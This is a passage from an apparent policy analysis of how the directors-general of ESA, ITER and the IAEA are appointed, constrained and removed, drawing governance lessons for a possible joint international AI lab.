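Aschbacher won the post in 2020 after a contest that mixed recruitment with diplomacy. A committee led by the council's chair, Anna Rathsman of Sweden, spent five months considering candidates, according to de Selding in *ESA group nominates Josef Aschbacher as next ESA Director-General*. For the previous vacancy, in 2014, applicants had to be nationals of member states and eligible for security clearance from their own national authorities. If the clearance rule still applies, a government can probably stop one of its own citizens from becoming director-general.

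Aschbacher's last two rivals were Pedro Duque, a former astronaut who was then Spain's science minister, and Christian Hauglie-Hanssen, the head of Norway's space agency. Atalayar's *Pedro Duque loses the poker game for the European Space Agency Directorate* (2020), a Spanish account that is hostile to Duque's government, describes heads of government backing their national candidates. Spain's prime minister wrote to the selection committee. Spain had also raised its ESA funding by nearly €600 million for 2020 to 2026, which Duque's team expected to help him.

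In an informal vote in late November, Aschbacher reportedly won the support of 18 of the 22 member states of the time, three more than he needed, according to Agence Europe's *Josef Aschbacher elected head of European Space Agency* (2020). SpaceWatch.Global (2020) relayed an Austrian newspaper's report that Rathsman would put only Aschbacher's name to the council. The council formally appointed him on 17 December, thus ratifying a choice that governments had already made in private.

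The result was unusual, because Austria paid only about 2% of ESA's budget. Large contributors have no extra votes in the appointment. Even so, people from France, Germany and Italy, the three largest contributors, had led the agency since 1984, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Aschbacher to Succeed Woerner as Head of ESA* (2020). Aschbacher had worked at ESA for much of his career and was running its Earth-observation programmes. He had already shown that he could persuade governments to pay for them, since they had done very well at the 2019 ministerial meeting, according to Agence Europe's *Josef Aschbacher appointed head of ESA* (2020).

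### Jan Wörner's departure

His predecessor, the German engineer Jan Wörner, took office in July 2015. According to a post on Wörner's ESA blog, the term is by custom four years, and the council can extend it twice. Wörner wanted terms of six, three and three years instead, to fit the three-year cycle of ministerial meetings. In 2018 the council gave him two more years, which avoided a change of leader while ESA was preparing its 2019 funding request.

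On 1 February 2020 Woerner told staff that he did not want to go through another campaign against him. Space Intel Report's *ESA chief Woerner, sick of campaign of innuendo about him* dates the first campaign to 2015 and 2016, while SpaceNews (2020) dates it to 2018. On 3 February he wrote that he would stay as long as the member states trusted him. By the end of the month he had decided not to seek another term, and said that ESA needed someone younger. Governments never had to vote on whether to keep him, so it is unclear whether he would have had enough support. In May he wrote on his ESA blog (ESA, 2020) that the director-general's powers needed to be "evaluated and changed".

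Wörner then left four months early. In December 2020 he had said he was eager to serve until his contract ended on 30 June, but in January he and Rathsman agreed that Aschbacher would take over on 1 March. SpaceNews (2021) reported that Wörner's reasons included planning for the 2022 ministerial meeting and difficult negotiations with the European Union over joint programmes. Some observers had blamed part of that difficulty on a disagreement between Wörner and a senior EU official. This does not prove that governments pushed him out, but the council was able to change its director-general early without a dismissal vote.

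In 2023 the council approved a second four-year term for Aschbacher, from 1 March 2025 until early 2029. He therefore knew at the Bremen meeting that he would keep his job however much money the ministers subscribed. He will still be in office for the 2028 meeting, when a third term may be under discussion.

### Optional programmes in an AI lab

CERN's members can also decline a programme, but its work centres on a few large machines that they mostly pay for together. ESA's director-general has to win support for dozens of separate programmes, and a government that dislikes one can decline to fund it. The two-thirds vote required for dismissal protects both directors-general equally, but it does not oblige governments to fund ESA's plans.

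A joint AI lab could adopt optional programmes to keep governments with different aims in the same organisation. One group might pay for medical models and another for cyber defence. But founders would have to be careful about which of ESA's rules they copied. Article IX of the ESA convention gives any state that helped fund a programme the right to request the programme's products for its own use. A similar clause in an AI lab could entitle every state that helped fund a training run to a copy of the model weights.

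Safety testing would be a poor candidate for optional funding, because states that paid nothing would still benefit from it. ESA's mandatory science programme is a better model, but the lab should probably set its budget by a two-thirds vote, so that no single government could keep the budget low.

The rule that only participants vote is harder to adapt. A state that stays out of a Mars mission loses little if the mission fails, but a state that refuses to pay for a dangerous AI model may still be harmed by it. Under ESA's rule, that state would have given up its vote on how the project went ahead.

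## ITER: a director who could not command the project

ESA's director-general has to persuade governments to pay, but once they have, the agency chooses the companies and signs the contracts. ITER's members, who are building a reactor to show that fusing hydrogen nuclei can produce useful amounts of energy, kept most of that work for themselves. Each member makes some of the parts at home, so the director-general has to assemble a machine that others have largely ordered and paid for.

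ITER's seven members are China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea, the United States and Euratom. Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, acts for the countries of the European Union. France, where the reactor is located, takes part through Euratom and has no vote of its own.

### What the agreement reserves for the members

The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006) gives the director-general broad powers, but Article 6 leaves the largest decisions to the council, and many of them require every member to agree. Article 7 makes the director-general the chief executive, who must take "all measures necessary" to manage the organisation. He or she prepares the budget and the project plan, appoints and directs the staff, and is responsible for safety and for the quality of components.

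| Council decision | Votes required |
|---|---|
| Appoint, replace or extend the director-general | All seven members |
| Set the main management structure and the size of the staff | All seven, on the director-general's proposal |
| Set the total budget for each phase | All seven, on the director-general's proposal |
| Change the staff regulations | All seven, on the director-general's proposal |
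| Change how members share the costs | All seven |
| Appoint senior staff | Weighted vote if consensus fails, on the director-general's proposal |
| Adopt the annual budget | Weighted vote if consensus fails |

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2006) explains the weighted vote. During construction, Euratom has three votes and each of the other six members has one, and a decision needs six of the nine votes. The other members can therefore pass such a decision against Euratom's opposition, but only if they all agree.

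A director-general serves for five years, and the council can extend the appointment once, by up to five more. Articles 6 and 7 set no grounds for replacing a director-general, so simple disagreement would be enough if all seven members shared it.

Under Article 8, which deals with resources, each member contributes through a "domestic agency" that the member sets up and the director-general does not control. Euratom took on five elevenths of the construction costs and the other members one eleventh each. Members were to provide more than 80% of this in kind, as finished components or seconded staff, and they divided the components into about 90 packages. They chose this arrangement because each wanted its own companies to learn how to build a fusion reactor.

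A member that has promised a component must deliver it whatever it costs. *Fusion Energy*, a 2014 report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, shows that the US Department of Energy's cost estimate for its 9% share of construction rose from $1.1 billion in 2006 to $3.9 billion by 2013.

The director-general's organisation sets the technical specifications, while the domestic agencies pay for the work. The *2014-2015 Progress Report to the Council of the European Union* by Fusion for Energy, Europe's domestic agency, calls this a "misalignment of responsibilities". Until 2015 the central organisation had no adequate way to compensate an agency when a design change made a part more expensive. The director-general could therefore order improvements without paying for them, which gave the agencies good reason to resist.

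### The post promised to Japan

The members had bargained over the director-general's post before the organisation existed. By December 2003 the negotiations had stalled over the choice between two sites, Cadarache in France and Rokkasho in Japan. In June 2005 ministers meeting in Moscow chose Cadarache, and Euratom compensated Japan. According to the European Commission, Euratom gave up component work worth about 10% of construction costs to Japanese suppliers and accepted that Japan would have a larger share of the staff than its contribution justified. Each side also promised €339 million for joint research in Japan. Euratom also agreed to support a Japanese nominee for director-general.

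Kaname Ikeda, a Japanese diplomat, became the first director-general and left in 2010, before he had served five years. According to Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues* (2014), the partners then extended Japan's privilege of filling the post and chose the Japanese fusion scientist Osamu Motojima. Japan could have vetoed the change but had little reason to, because it kept the post.

### The Madia assessment

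The agreement requires the council to commission an independent assessment of ITER's management every two years. The first two were critical, and an Indian team had already raised many of the same problems in 2011. For the third, in 2013, the council hired a firm led by William Madia, a former director of two American national laboratories. Two other Americans, the physicist Charles Shank and the former energy official T. J. Glauthier, helped him, according to Fusion Power Associates' *ITER Council Focuses on Management* (2014).

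By then ITER was in obvious trouble. Science (2014) reported that the expected completion date had slipped from 2016 to 2020 and that the estimated cost had tripled to at least €16 billion. In June 2013, disputes over the design had stopped work on the reactor's foundations for eight months.

The council received the assessment in November 2013 and agreed with its findings, according to ITER (2013). At a special session the following February, it unanimously approved reforms in response to every recommendation, according to ITER (2014). It also let only a few managers and council members see the assessment. Robert Iotti, the council's American chairman, told Science that members had feared outsiders would take it as evidence of "a major failure". The New Yorker published a leaked summary anyway, in which Madia's team wrote that the project was "in a malaise and could drift out of control".

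Madia's team made 11 recommendations, which included bringing in a new director-general sooner than planned, cutting the number of senior managers, producing a realistic schedule, reducing bureaucracy and strengthening the nuclear safety culture. The team also wanted better systems engineering, which ensures that separately designed parts will function together. As Iotti summarised it, the team was telling the council to start behaving like a board of directors.

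Much of the assessment concerned slow decisions. According to Fusion for Energy's account, many decisions needed consensus among the seven members, which did not suit a first-of-a-kind project, and small problems took "an inordinate amount of time and energy to solve". The approved schedules reflected a political wish to finish by a certain date more than what the organisation and the agencies could deliver. *How to Manage Such a Complex Program* (Claessens, 2020) quotes another passage, which attributes "protracted debates" to an academic culture.

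According to Science, the assessment found that the council acted only on unanimous decisions. The agreement did not always require unanimity, since Article 6 allows a weighted vote on matters such as the annual budget and senior appointments. The members seem to have given one another vetoes on these matters, perhaps because they thought it unwise to outvote a government that was making an essential part of the reactor.

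A domestic agency in conflict with the director-general's central management also sometimes went to its own government's council delegates, who then put pressure on the management. Iotti called this antagonism one of the project's biggest problems.

Governments also had people inside the management. Bigot, Motojima's successor, wrote in Nature in 2015 that deputy directors-general from each member had run large departments while also acting as official representatives of their home governments. This is hard to reconcile with Article 7, under which staff may not take instructions from any government. Changing the management structure was difficult because it needed the consent of every government that stood to lose a deputy.

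### How far Motojima was to blame

Iotti said one could read the assessment as an indictment of Motojima, but that some of the obstacles he faced were "not under his control". This defence is strong because Motojima had not designed the system of domestic agencies or written the voting rules, and he could not have changed either without the members' consent. Iotti acknowledged that the inefficiencies "were built in with the full consent of the parties".

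Motojima said that nationality had sometimes prevented him from appointing the best-qualified people. Iotti disagreed, and told Physics Today that Motojima had always had the power to appoint them but had not always been willing to resist political pressure. Iotti was right about the formal power, because the council can appoint senior staff only if the director-general proposes them. But a director-general who refused a government's candidate would still depend on that government's agency for components, so using the power could be risky.

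The central organisation was itself responsible for some of the failings. Fusion for Energy complained that design data for the buildings arrived late and that the designs then kept changing. Some of its work was up to about 45 months behind. The agency had a reason to blame others for its delays, but Bigot's later decision to stop changing the buildings suggests that the complaint was fair. People who had worked closely with ITER officials also told Science that Motojima insisted on consensus and met daily with a circle of Japanese staff outside the normal management structure. The agreement did not require him to do either.

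Motojima said he agreed with all 11 recommendations, including the one about replacing him. The council unanimously accepted the need for a new director-general, but Bigot did not take over until March 2015, more than 15 months after the council had received the assessment. Motojima's term was due to end that June, so the change shortened it by only about three months. There is no public sign that Japan delayed the change.

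### What Bigot obtained

Bernard Bigot had run France's atomic energy commission for 12 years and had followed ITER as the French government's representative. He took the job of director-general on condition that it came with "full authority over the whole project", and he gave the council his plan in January 2015, before it formally appointed him. He probably had the most influence then, because the members needed someone all seven could accept and he could still refuse.

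The members agreed to his plan without amending the treaty. Bigot set up an Executive Project Board, where he and the heads of the domestic agencies met at least once a month to settle disputes. Staff from the central organisation and the agencies began working in joint teams on particular parts of the reactor. Only two deputy directors-general would now need the council's approval, according to Physics Today's *New ITER head is confident the fusion energy project will succeed*. Bigot told the council that he would put skill and experience first when hiring. An organisation chart from ITER (2026) still has two deputies, although one of them, Yutaka Kamada, represented Japan on the council until 2022, according to ITER.

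Bigot also requested a reserve fund that he could spend without asking for approval, with contributions from every agency. He wrote that such a fund should equal about 20% of fabrication costs. Fusion for Energy describes a narrower fund, which compensated agencies when the central organisation's design changes raised their costs. The Executive Project Board decided how to allocate it. Bigot therefore still had to persuade the agencies, but they no longer had to pay for every change he ordered.

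The agencies remained separate legal entities, and each answered to its own overseers. Fusion for Energy, for example, accounts for its spending to its governing board, the Council of the European Union and the European Parliament. Bigot's "full authority" depended on bodies like these choosing to cooperate.

They cooperated at first, with good results. In June 2015 Bigot blocked further changes that would affect the design of the buildings. In the following months Fusion for Energy finalised the design of three levels of the main reactor complex and approved a fourth. The agency's score for meeting planned milestones rose from an average of 63% in 2014 to 78% in 2015. Bigot cannot take all the credit, because Fusion for Energy also got a new acting director, Pietro Barabaschi, in the same month that Bigot started.

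Motojima could arguably have frozen the designs under Article 7 too, since the treaty's wording was the same in 2013 as in 2015. But the members had been badly frightened in the meantime, and they had promised to support Bigot before he arrived. Even so, when he presented a new long-term schedule in November 2015, the council approved only the milestones for the next two years and asked for an independent review of the rest.

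Claessens, a former press contact for ITER, writes that Bigot liked to fire people with immediate effect. The International Labour Organization's tribunal, which hears complaints from staff of many international bodies, ruled against ITER in several cases.

### The delays that followed

Bigot's new powers did not let him make members pay their contributions. The United States cut its annual contribution by about half in 2017 and 2018, and Bigot went to Washington to ask ministers and officials to restore it, according to *Nuclear fusion project faces delay over US budget cuts* (2017). He could only warn them that the whole project would be late.

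The council later gave Bigot a second term, which ITER's *Steady at the helm* presented as a guarantee of continuity during the reactor's assembly. He died in office in May 2022. ITER's website still gave December 2025 as the machine's start date. Scientific American reported in 2023 that the problems behind the next delay had been building for several years, and that the organisation had been "extremely slow" to disclose them.

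This counts seriously against Bigot's reforms, although it is hard to tell how much he withheld from the council and how much the council withheld from the public. The heads of the domestic agencies attended his board's meetings every month, so the members probably had other sources of information. They may have found it as convenient as he did to keep the old date.

In September 2022 the council unanimously chose Barabaschi, an Italian engineer, as his successor. The choice needed Russia's consent, seven months after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. CERN could let its agreement with Russia lapse because Russia was only an observer there, but Russia is a full member of ITER and supplies components. Russia still has a role in the project despite EU sanctions, according to Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026).

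Barabaschi said his priority would be to better integrate the central organisation and the domestic agencies, according to ANS Nuclear Cafe's *Fusion veteran Barabaschi selected as ITER director general* (2022). Bigot had promised the same seven years earlier, so his reforms evidently left much of the problem unsolved.

In June 2024 Barabaschi presented the council with a new plan. Nuclear News' *ITER leaders propose a decade of work before D-D operations in 2035* (2024) describes a first research phase with the hydrogen isotope deuterium, starting in 2035. Full operation would begin in 2039, 12 years later than in the official 2014 schedule, and cost another $5.2 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *ITER*. A biography of Barabaschi from ITER (2026) attributes the revision to the pandemic and to technical adjustments. But the pandemic can hardly account for most of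 the delay, and US officials had already called the 2014 schedule unrealistic.

### Good progress and less money in 2026

Since then ITER has kept to its plan. ITER (2025) reported that the project was somewhat ahead of schedule and under its planned costs in both 2024 and 2025. In July 2026 workers installed the sixth of nine sections of the reactor's core almost six months early, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). They added the seventh in late November, and the last two are due in 2027, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026). This is an improvement on 2011 to 2014, when the project met only about 60% of its milestones, although a newly rewritten schedule is easier to keep.

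In its June 2026 press release, the council praised this progress and affirmed the members' "strong commitment" (ITER, 2026). At the same meeting, it told Barabaschi to cut staff. The details come from Renouveau & Démocratie's *Staff reductions decided at the ITER Organization (IO) in July 2026* (2026), a letter from three unions of EU staff that oppose the cuts. Several members were expected to pay less cash from 2026 to 2028, and Barabaschi told employees to expect a shortfall of about €170 million a year, or 20% of ITER's income. He estimated that 6% to 8% of posts would have to be cut, or roughly 65 to 87 of the 1,092 staff ITER had at the end of 2025 (ITER, 2026).

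The United States may be one of the members paying less. The Department of Energy's *FY 2026 Fusion Energy Sciences Budget Request* reduced funding for ITER while officials reassessed how the project fits into American strategy. The EU's auditors warned that the estimated cost of Europe's contribution had risen by €4.2 billion to €25.8 billion (Feore, 2026, *Brussels bets on fusion power*).

Before the dismissals, the council also changed the staff regulations to reduce notice periods and severance pay. Such changes require unanimity, so the members that were withholding cash must have accepted them. Barabaschi has postponed work on about 20 systems. According to the unions, he has indicated that his successor, expected to be appointed at the end of 2027, will decide whether to resume it.

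### The effect of a single veto

If six of ITER's seven members want to dismiss a director-general two years into a five-year term, the seventh can keep that person in office for the remaining three years. The seventh can also block an extension that the other six want when the term ends. At CERN, blocking either decision takes more than a third of the member states, which now means nine of 25.

Early in the first term, a director-general therefore needs the support of only one government to stay in office. As the term runs out, the director-general needs all seven to agree to an extension and has reason to avoid offending any of them. The extension can be for "up to five years", so a reluctant government could also demand a shorter one or ask for something in return for its consent. In a second term, the director-general has no further extension to seek and can be much bolder.

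The rule also gives a government bargaining power when its own national holds the post, because it can agree to a replacement on condition that it names the successor. Ikeda's departure in 2010 fits this pattern, although no public record proves that Japan set such a condition.

Job security gave ITER's directors-general little executive independence. Motojima was very difficult to dismiss, but he could not make a domestic agency deliver a component on time. Bigot gained authority because the members agreed to settle disputes on his board and share the cost of his design changes, although the way they could remove him stayed the same. Founders of a joint AI lab would face a similar problem if members contributed computing time, data or safety testing through their own national bodies. The director would need a way to change what those bodies deliver, and cash to pay for the changes.

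Requiring a unanimous vote to dismiss the director would be more dangerous in an AI lab than it has been at ITER. A director who secretly gave one member's government a copy of the model weights could expect that government to veto the dismissal. ITER's council could wait more than 15 months for a new director-general because its reactor was still years from operating, but an AI lab might train and deploy several models in that time.

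## The IAEA: weak powers on paper, strong influence through information

ITER's director-general has broad powers under the founding agreement but has often struggled to use them. The IAEA's statute, by contrast, treats the director-general as an administrator who works for the Board of Governors. Governments have still fought hard over the post, because so much can depend on what its holder reports.

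The agency opened in Vienna in 1957. It promotes civilian nuclear power, and its inspectors check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The agency calls these checks safeguards.

### An administrator under the Board's control

Article VII of the IAEA statute calls the director-general the "chief administrative officer", whereas the founders of CERN, ESA and ITER chose "chief executive officer". The Board appoints the director-general for four years, with the approval of the General Conference, the yearly meeting of all members. The director-general hires and organises the staff but must follow the Board's regulations. He or she also prepares the first draft of the budget and, under the IAEA's *Rules and Procedures of the Board of Governors*, the Board's provisional agenda. These powers are useful, but Article VII makes the director-general "subject to the control of"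 the Board and lists no exceptions.

Thirteen of the Board's 35 seats go to the states that the outgoing Board considers most advanced in nuclear technology, either worldwide or in their region. The General Conference elects the other 22 members for two years, and most of them cannot stand again immediately. The leading nuclear states can therefore stay on the Board year after year. A director-general who offends one of them will probably find it still on the Board when reappointment comes up.

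The statute contains no procedure for removing a director-general. The OPCW's treaty had none either when its members dismissed their director-general in 2002. The IAEA's statute also doesn't limit the number of terms. Sigvard Eklund served five and Hans Blix four, according to *The IAEA* (Rauf, 2019), an article by a former official who worked for two directors-general. In 2012 the Joint Inspection Unit, which reviews management across the UN system, recommended a maximum of two terms, but the Board had not acted on this by 2019. Yukiya Amano had promised in his 2009 campaign to stop at two terms, but he began a third in 2017 and the Board did not object.

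### The two-thirds majority

Article VII does not specify what majority the Board needs to appoint a director-general. Article VI requires a two-thirds majority for the amount of the budget and a simple majority for everything else, unless the Board decides by simple majority that other questions also need two thirds. The rule for appointments therefore comes from the Board's practice.

That practice took a long time to settle. The IAEA's *Rule and Policy on the Appointment of the Director General* (1991) records that the General Conference asked the Board in 1990 to adopt proper procedures. According to IAEA minutes of a Board discussion, the Philippine governor complained that there was still neither a rule nor a policy, and he thought this helped explain why two directors-general had come from the same country. The procedure the Board adopted in August 2019 followed its methods from 1997,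 according to Rauf, and requires two thirds of the members voting. If all 35 vote, a candidate needs 24 votes and any 12 members can block. Since a simple majority can impose this requirement, a simple majority could presumably drop it too, so founders who want a high threshold should put it in the treaty.

Any member state may nominate candidates. The Board first seeks consensus, using informal polls to test support. If it finds none, it votes in rounds and eliminates whoever comes last. If two candidates remain and neither wins two thirds after three more rounds, the Board holds a separate yes-or-no vote on the leader, and then on the runner-up if the leader fails. If both fail, nominations start again. Rauf thinks the separate votes encourage back-room deals to secure the missing support.

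The 2019 contest followed Amano's death in office. Cornel Feruta, the acting head, led Rafael Grossi of Argentina by 17 votes to 16 in a ballot that the IAEA (2019) reported that October. Grossi then moved ahead by 20 to 14, according to the IAEA, still three votes short of winning. He finally won by 24 to 10. The Board appointed him by acclamation, so the formal decision does not record that ten governments had preferred someone else.

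A candidate who needs so many votes has reason to please many governments. In October 2009, shortly before Amano took office, American diplomats in Vienna wrote in a cable, later released by WikiLeaks, that he was "solidly in the U.S. court on every key strategic decision", including senior appointments and the handling of Iran. This is the diplomats' account, and Amano may have been flattering them, but it suggests that the clause against outside instructions can't stop a candidate from giving assurances before taking office.

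### From the inspector to the Security Council

The director-general's influence comes mainly from the agency's inspection reports. Article XII.C of the statute sets out what happens when inspectors find that a state has broken its commitments:

| Step | What the statute requires | Where judgement enters |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Inspectors verify a state's nuclear accounts and determine whether it is complying | Where to look, and whether a discrepancy is a mistake or a breach |
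| Inspectors to director-general | They report any non-compliance | Whether the evidence is strong enough |
| Director-general to Board | The director-general "shall thereupon transmit the report" | Formally none, but in practice timing, wording and emphasis |
| Board's finding | The Board calls on the state to correct any non-compliance that it "finds to have occurred" | Whether there was non-compliance, by simple majority |
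| Board to United Nations | The Board reports to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly | Formally none, but in practice when to do it |
| Further measures | If the state does not correct the problem in a reasonable time, the Board may cut off assistance and recall materials | What time is reasonable, and whether to act |

The Security Council then decides for itself whether to impose sanctions, and any of its five permanent members can veto them.

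The director-general does more than pass on inspectors' findings, because those findings are rarely as simple as "non-compliance". Inspectors are more likely to find unexplained uranium particles, or that the state has demolished a building. The director-general turns this evidence into a report, and the Board votes on the basis of it. Most inspections now take place under agreements linked to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which give the reports even more weight. These agreements let the Board act if it finds, based on the director-general's information, that the agency cannot verify that a state has diverted no nuclear material.

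The first years of the dispute over Iran show how much room this leaves. In November 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, then director-general, reported that Iran had hidden enrichment work from inspectors for many years, but that there was so far no evidence linking it to a weapons programme. American officials objected strongly to the statement about evidence. The Board did not formally find Iran in non-compliance until September 2005, and did not refer the matter to the Security Council until February 2006. The vote might have come considerably earlier if the report had omitted that statement or made it less prominent.

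Rauf argues that the director-general takes direction from the Board on policy, money and management, but "stands in judgement of States" when drawing safeguards conclusions and should take direction from nobody on those. The division is sensible, because nobody would trust findings that the Board could edit. But it rests on convention, since the control clause in Article VII covers everything the director-general does. The convention has probably lasted because members gain from it. A government that accuses another of building a bomb is far more persuasive if the agency's head, whom it does not control, has reported the same facts.

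### How ElBaradei won a third term

ElBaradei, an Egyptian lawyer, became director-general in 1997. In late 2002 the Security Council sent inspectors back into Iraq and put the IAEA in charge of the nuclear inspections. The United States argued that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, citing aluminium tubes that could be used in enrichment machines and reports that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger.

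On 7 March 2003 ElBaradei told the Security Council that inspectors had found "no evidence or plausible indication" of a revived programme. He said they had found no sign that the tubes were for anything but rockets, and that the documents about Niger were not authentic. One letter carried the signature of a minister who had left office more than a decade earlier. ElBaradei was reporting under the Council's own resolutions, so he could go to it directly without waiting for the Board to agree on a finding.

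His reports did not prevent the invasion, which began 13 days later. But they gave governments that opposed the war an argument that did not depend on believing Iraq, and they embarrassed the United States in public.

ElBaradei's second term was due to end in late 2005. The Bush administration opposed a third, arguing that heads of international organisations should serve no more than two. The principle was reasonable, but Eklund and Blix had both served longer. In December 2004 The Washington Post reported that American officials were searching intercepted phone calls between ElBaradei and Iranian diplomats for material to use against him. The administration also looked for a rival candidate, but none had come forward when nominations closed at the end of that month. In June 2005 ElBaradei met the US secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, and the United States dropped its opposition. The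 Board reappointed him by consensus a few days later.

The voting rule probably did most to protect him. The United States had one vote of 35 and would have needed about 11 other governments to join it to block him. In the UN Security Council in 1996, by contrast, the United States blocked a second term for Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali with a single veto, although the other 14 members supported him.

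It also helped that ElBaradei had been right about Iraq. By the autumn of 2004 the US government's own investigators had found no revived nuclear programme there, which made it awkward to argue that the agency needed a more reliable head. He also benefited from having no rival, because undecided governments had nobody else to vote for. And the United States by then wanted the Board to act against Iran. It needed other governments to believe the agency's reports, so it had reason to stop attacking the man who signed them. ElBaradei and the agency shared the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2005, too late to help him keep the job.

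These protections would have meant little if the Board could easily have dismissed him in 2003. The United States instead waited until his term ran out, and the evidence had come in by then.

### Grossi, Iran and the race for the UN

Grossi has faced the opposite accusation, that he is too close to Washington. In November 2024 the Board asked him for a comprehensive report on Iran's nuclear activities, which he delivered at the end of May 2025. It described undeclared nuclear work at three sites up to the early 2000s, and the agency also reported a growing stock of uranium enriched close to weapons grade. On 12 June the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions, and Israel began bombing Iran the next day.

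Iranian officials accused Grossi of helping to prepare the attack with a biased report, and in July Iran suspended cooperation with the agency. Grossi answered that inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb and that the decision to attack had been political. Iran's foreign ministry replied that he should have made this clear before the vote.

Grossi's defence seems strong on procedure, since the Board had requested the report and reached the conclusion itself. Iran's complaint about emphasis is harder to dismiss. ElBaradei had put his reassuring sentence in the report itself, while Grossi's got wide attention only after the bombing had started. That doesn't show Grossi was biased, because by 2025 Iran had enriched far more uranium and given inspectors much less access than in 2003. But there is no formal check on what a director-general chooses to stress.

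The accusation continued in November 2026, when a spokesman for Iran's foreign ministry complained of "one-sided and biased reporting", according to Al Jazeera's *Rafael Grossi is eyeing the UN’s top job* (2026). By then Grossi was running for UN Secretary-General as Argentina's nominee while remaining at the IAEA. His second term there lasts until 2 December 2027, according to *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) Secretariat*, a profile by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit.

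A candidate for Secretary-General needs at least nine of the Security Council's 15 votes and no veto from Britain, China, France, Russia or the United States, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026). The General Assembly must then approve the choice. Grossi was therefore asking for support from governments with a direct interest in his reports. Russia, for example, has occupied Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant since March 2022, and the agency regularly reports on conditions there.

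Grossi has presented himself as a practical diplomat. At a press conference in June 2026, he said that a UN Secretary-General is not a secular pope or a judge, but exists to solve problems and must keep talking to leading political figures, according to the Egyptian news site Vetogate (2026). This is a reasonable view of the UN job, but it fits his present one less well. The head of an inspectorate has to judge states, and some of them will not want to talk to him afterwards.

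By 4 December the Security Council had still not recommended a candidate for secretary-general, with less than four weeks of António Guterres's term left. Grossi had come second in an earlier poll, with nine votes to encourage him and four to discourage him. In the tenth poll, on 30 November, he had seven votes to encourage and eight to discourage, and three of the eight came from permanent members, according to ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026). Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica led with 11 to 4, but two of the four votes against her came from permanent members.

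The ballots are secret, so it is unclear which permanent members opposed Grossi. Al Jazeera cites a South China Morning Post report that China had ruled him out as too close to Washington. If that is right, his work at the IAEA, or at least China's view of it, may have kept him from the promotion.

No public evidence shows that Grossi changed a report to win votes, but outsiders can't easily rule it out. ElBaradei needed a broad coalition to keep his job, and one angry government could not take it from him, whereas Grossi has needed the consent of five particular governments to get his next one. Readers can take anything he writes about Iran or Zaporizhzhia during the campaign as a bid for a vote. Even if that suspicion is unfair, it harms the agency, because the agency's influence depends on trust in its reports.

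### The Russian deputy and the custom of reserved posts

On 16 November 2026, during this campaign, Grossi sent the Board a note proposing Alexey Ferapontov as deputy director-general for nuclear energy. Ferapontov is deputy head of Rostekhnadzor, the Russian nuclear regulator. Grossi confirmed the plan at a news conference two days later, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Ukraine criticizes IAEA plan to appoint sanctioned Russian official to senior post* (2026).

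Some Russian reports described the appointment as complete. YAC News' *Grossi names sanctioned Russian regulator as IAEA deputy* (2026) traced these reports to Roman Ustinov, a Russian diplomat in Vienna, and found that the IAEA had made no announcement by 24 November. Ustinov himself said that Ferapontov had not yet signed a contract. On 3 December, Digges's *IAEA defends appointment of sanctioned Russian official despite Ukrainian and EU outcry* (2026) still described Ferapontov as "set to become" a deputy, with his arrival in Vienna planned for early 2027. Grossi has clearly chosen Ferapontov, who has not yet started work.

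Ukraine has sanctioned Ferapontov since February 2023 for his part in Russia's efforts to legitimise its seizure of the Zaporizhzhia plant. Rostekhnadzor has issued Russian licences for three of the plant's six reactors. The Ukrainian government demanded that Grossi reverse the decision, and the European Union expressed regret over it.

Neither could force a vote under the ordinary procedure, because the director-general makes the appointments. Grossi told the Board whom he had in mind and offered an informal briefing. On paper, he is considerably freer than the heads of CERN and ESA, who need their councils to appoint senior managers.

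Custom removes much of that freedom. According to Vesti.ru, a Russian state news site, Ustinov told Russian media that every head of the nuclear energy department since the agency's foundation had been Soviet or Russian. He had an interest in presenting the post as Russia's by tradition, but the last holder, Mikhail Chudakov, was Russian and had been there since 2015. The agency suspended Chudakov in September 2026 over a book he had written under a pseudonym containing derogatory remarks about women and sexual minorities. Custom also benefits other large states. The six department heads whom NTI lists include an American, a Chinese and a French official as well as Chudakov. In his note of 16 November, Grossi also proposed an American to run the management department.

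The statute gives this custom some support. Article VII makes competence and integrity the main test in hiring, but it also requires "due regard" for members' contributions to the agency and for geography. The UN Charter requires such regard only for geography. A large contributor can therefore argue for senior posts without asking the director-general to break any rule.

Grossi defended his choice by saying that he picks individuals. "I'm not appointing a country, I am not appointing a policy," he said, and he praised Ferapontov's expertise in nuclear safety. He also pointed out that a Russian had held the post before, but this weakens his defence, because a search based purely on expertise would be unlikely to produce a Russian every time.

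Alexander Nikitin, a nuclear expert at the environmental group Bellona, told Digges that some experts suspected a deal. Ukraine's foreign minister also brought up Grossi's UN campaign when he objected to the appointment. But the custom is enough to explain the choice of a Russian, and three permanent members were still discouraging Grossi's candidacy at the end of November. The custom is a weaker explanation for why Grossi picked an official whom Ukraine had sanctioned over Zaporizhzhia, since Russia has many other nuclear specialists.

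Reserved posts also affect the director-general's own election. According to Rauf, developing countries linked term limits to the distribution of senior posts during a Board meeting in 2009. UN inspectors had heard allegations that candidates promised jobs in return for votes. Once elected, a director-general can bypass deputies chosen for reserved posts. Rauf says the growing role of special assistants in the director-general's office had reduced the deputies' authority. He considers this bad management, and he may be right. One would also expect it from a director who has to accept some deputies for their nationality and would rather rely on people he or she has chosen freely.

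### An inspectorate compared with a laboratory

The IAEA's director-general reports on what governments do, while the director of a joint AI lab would mostly report on the lab's own models and so would have very different incentives. An inspectorate that uncovers a secret enrichment plant has shown that it works. A lab director who tells the council that a new model can help people make weapons may have to delay its deployment and explain why the lab built it. It would therefore be a mistake to give a lab director the freedom over findings that Rauf wants for the head of the IAEA. The people who test the models need that freedom, from the director as well as from governments.

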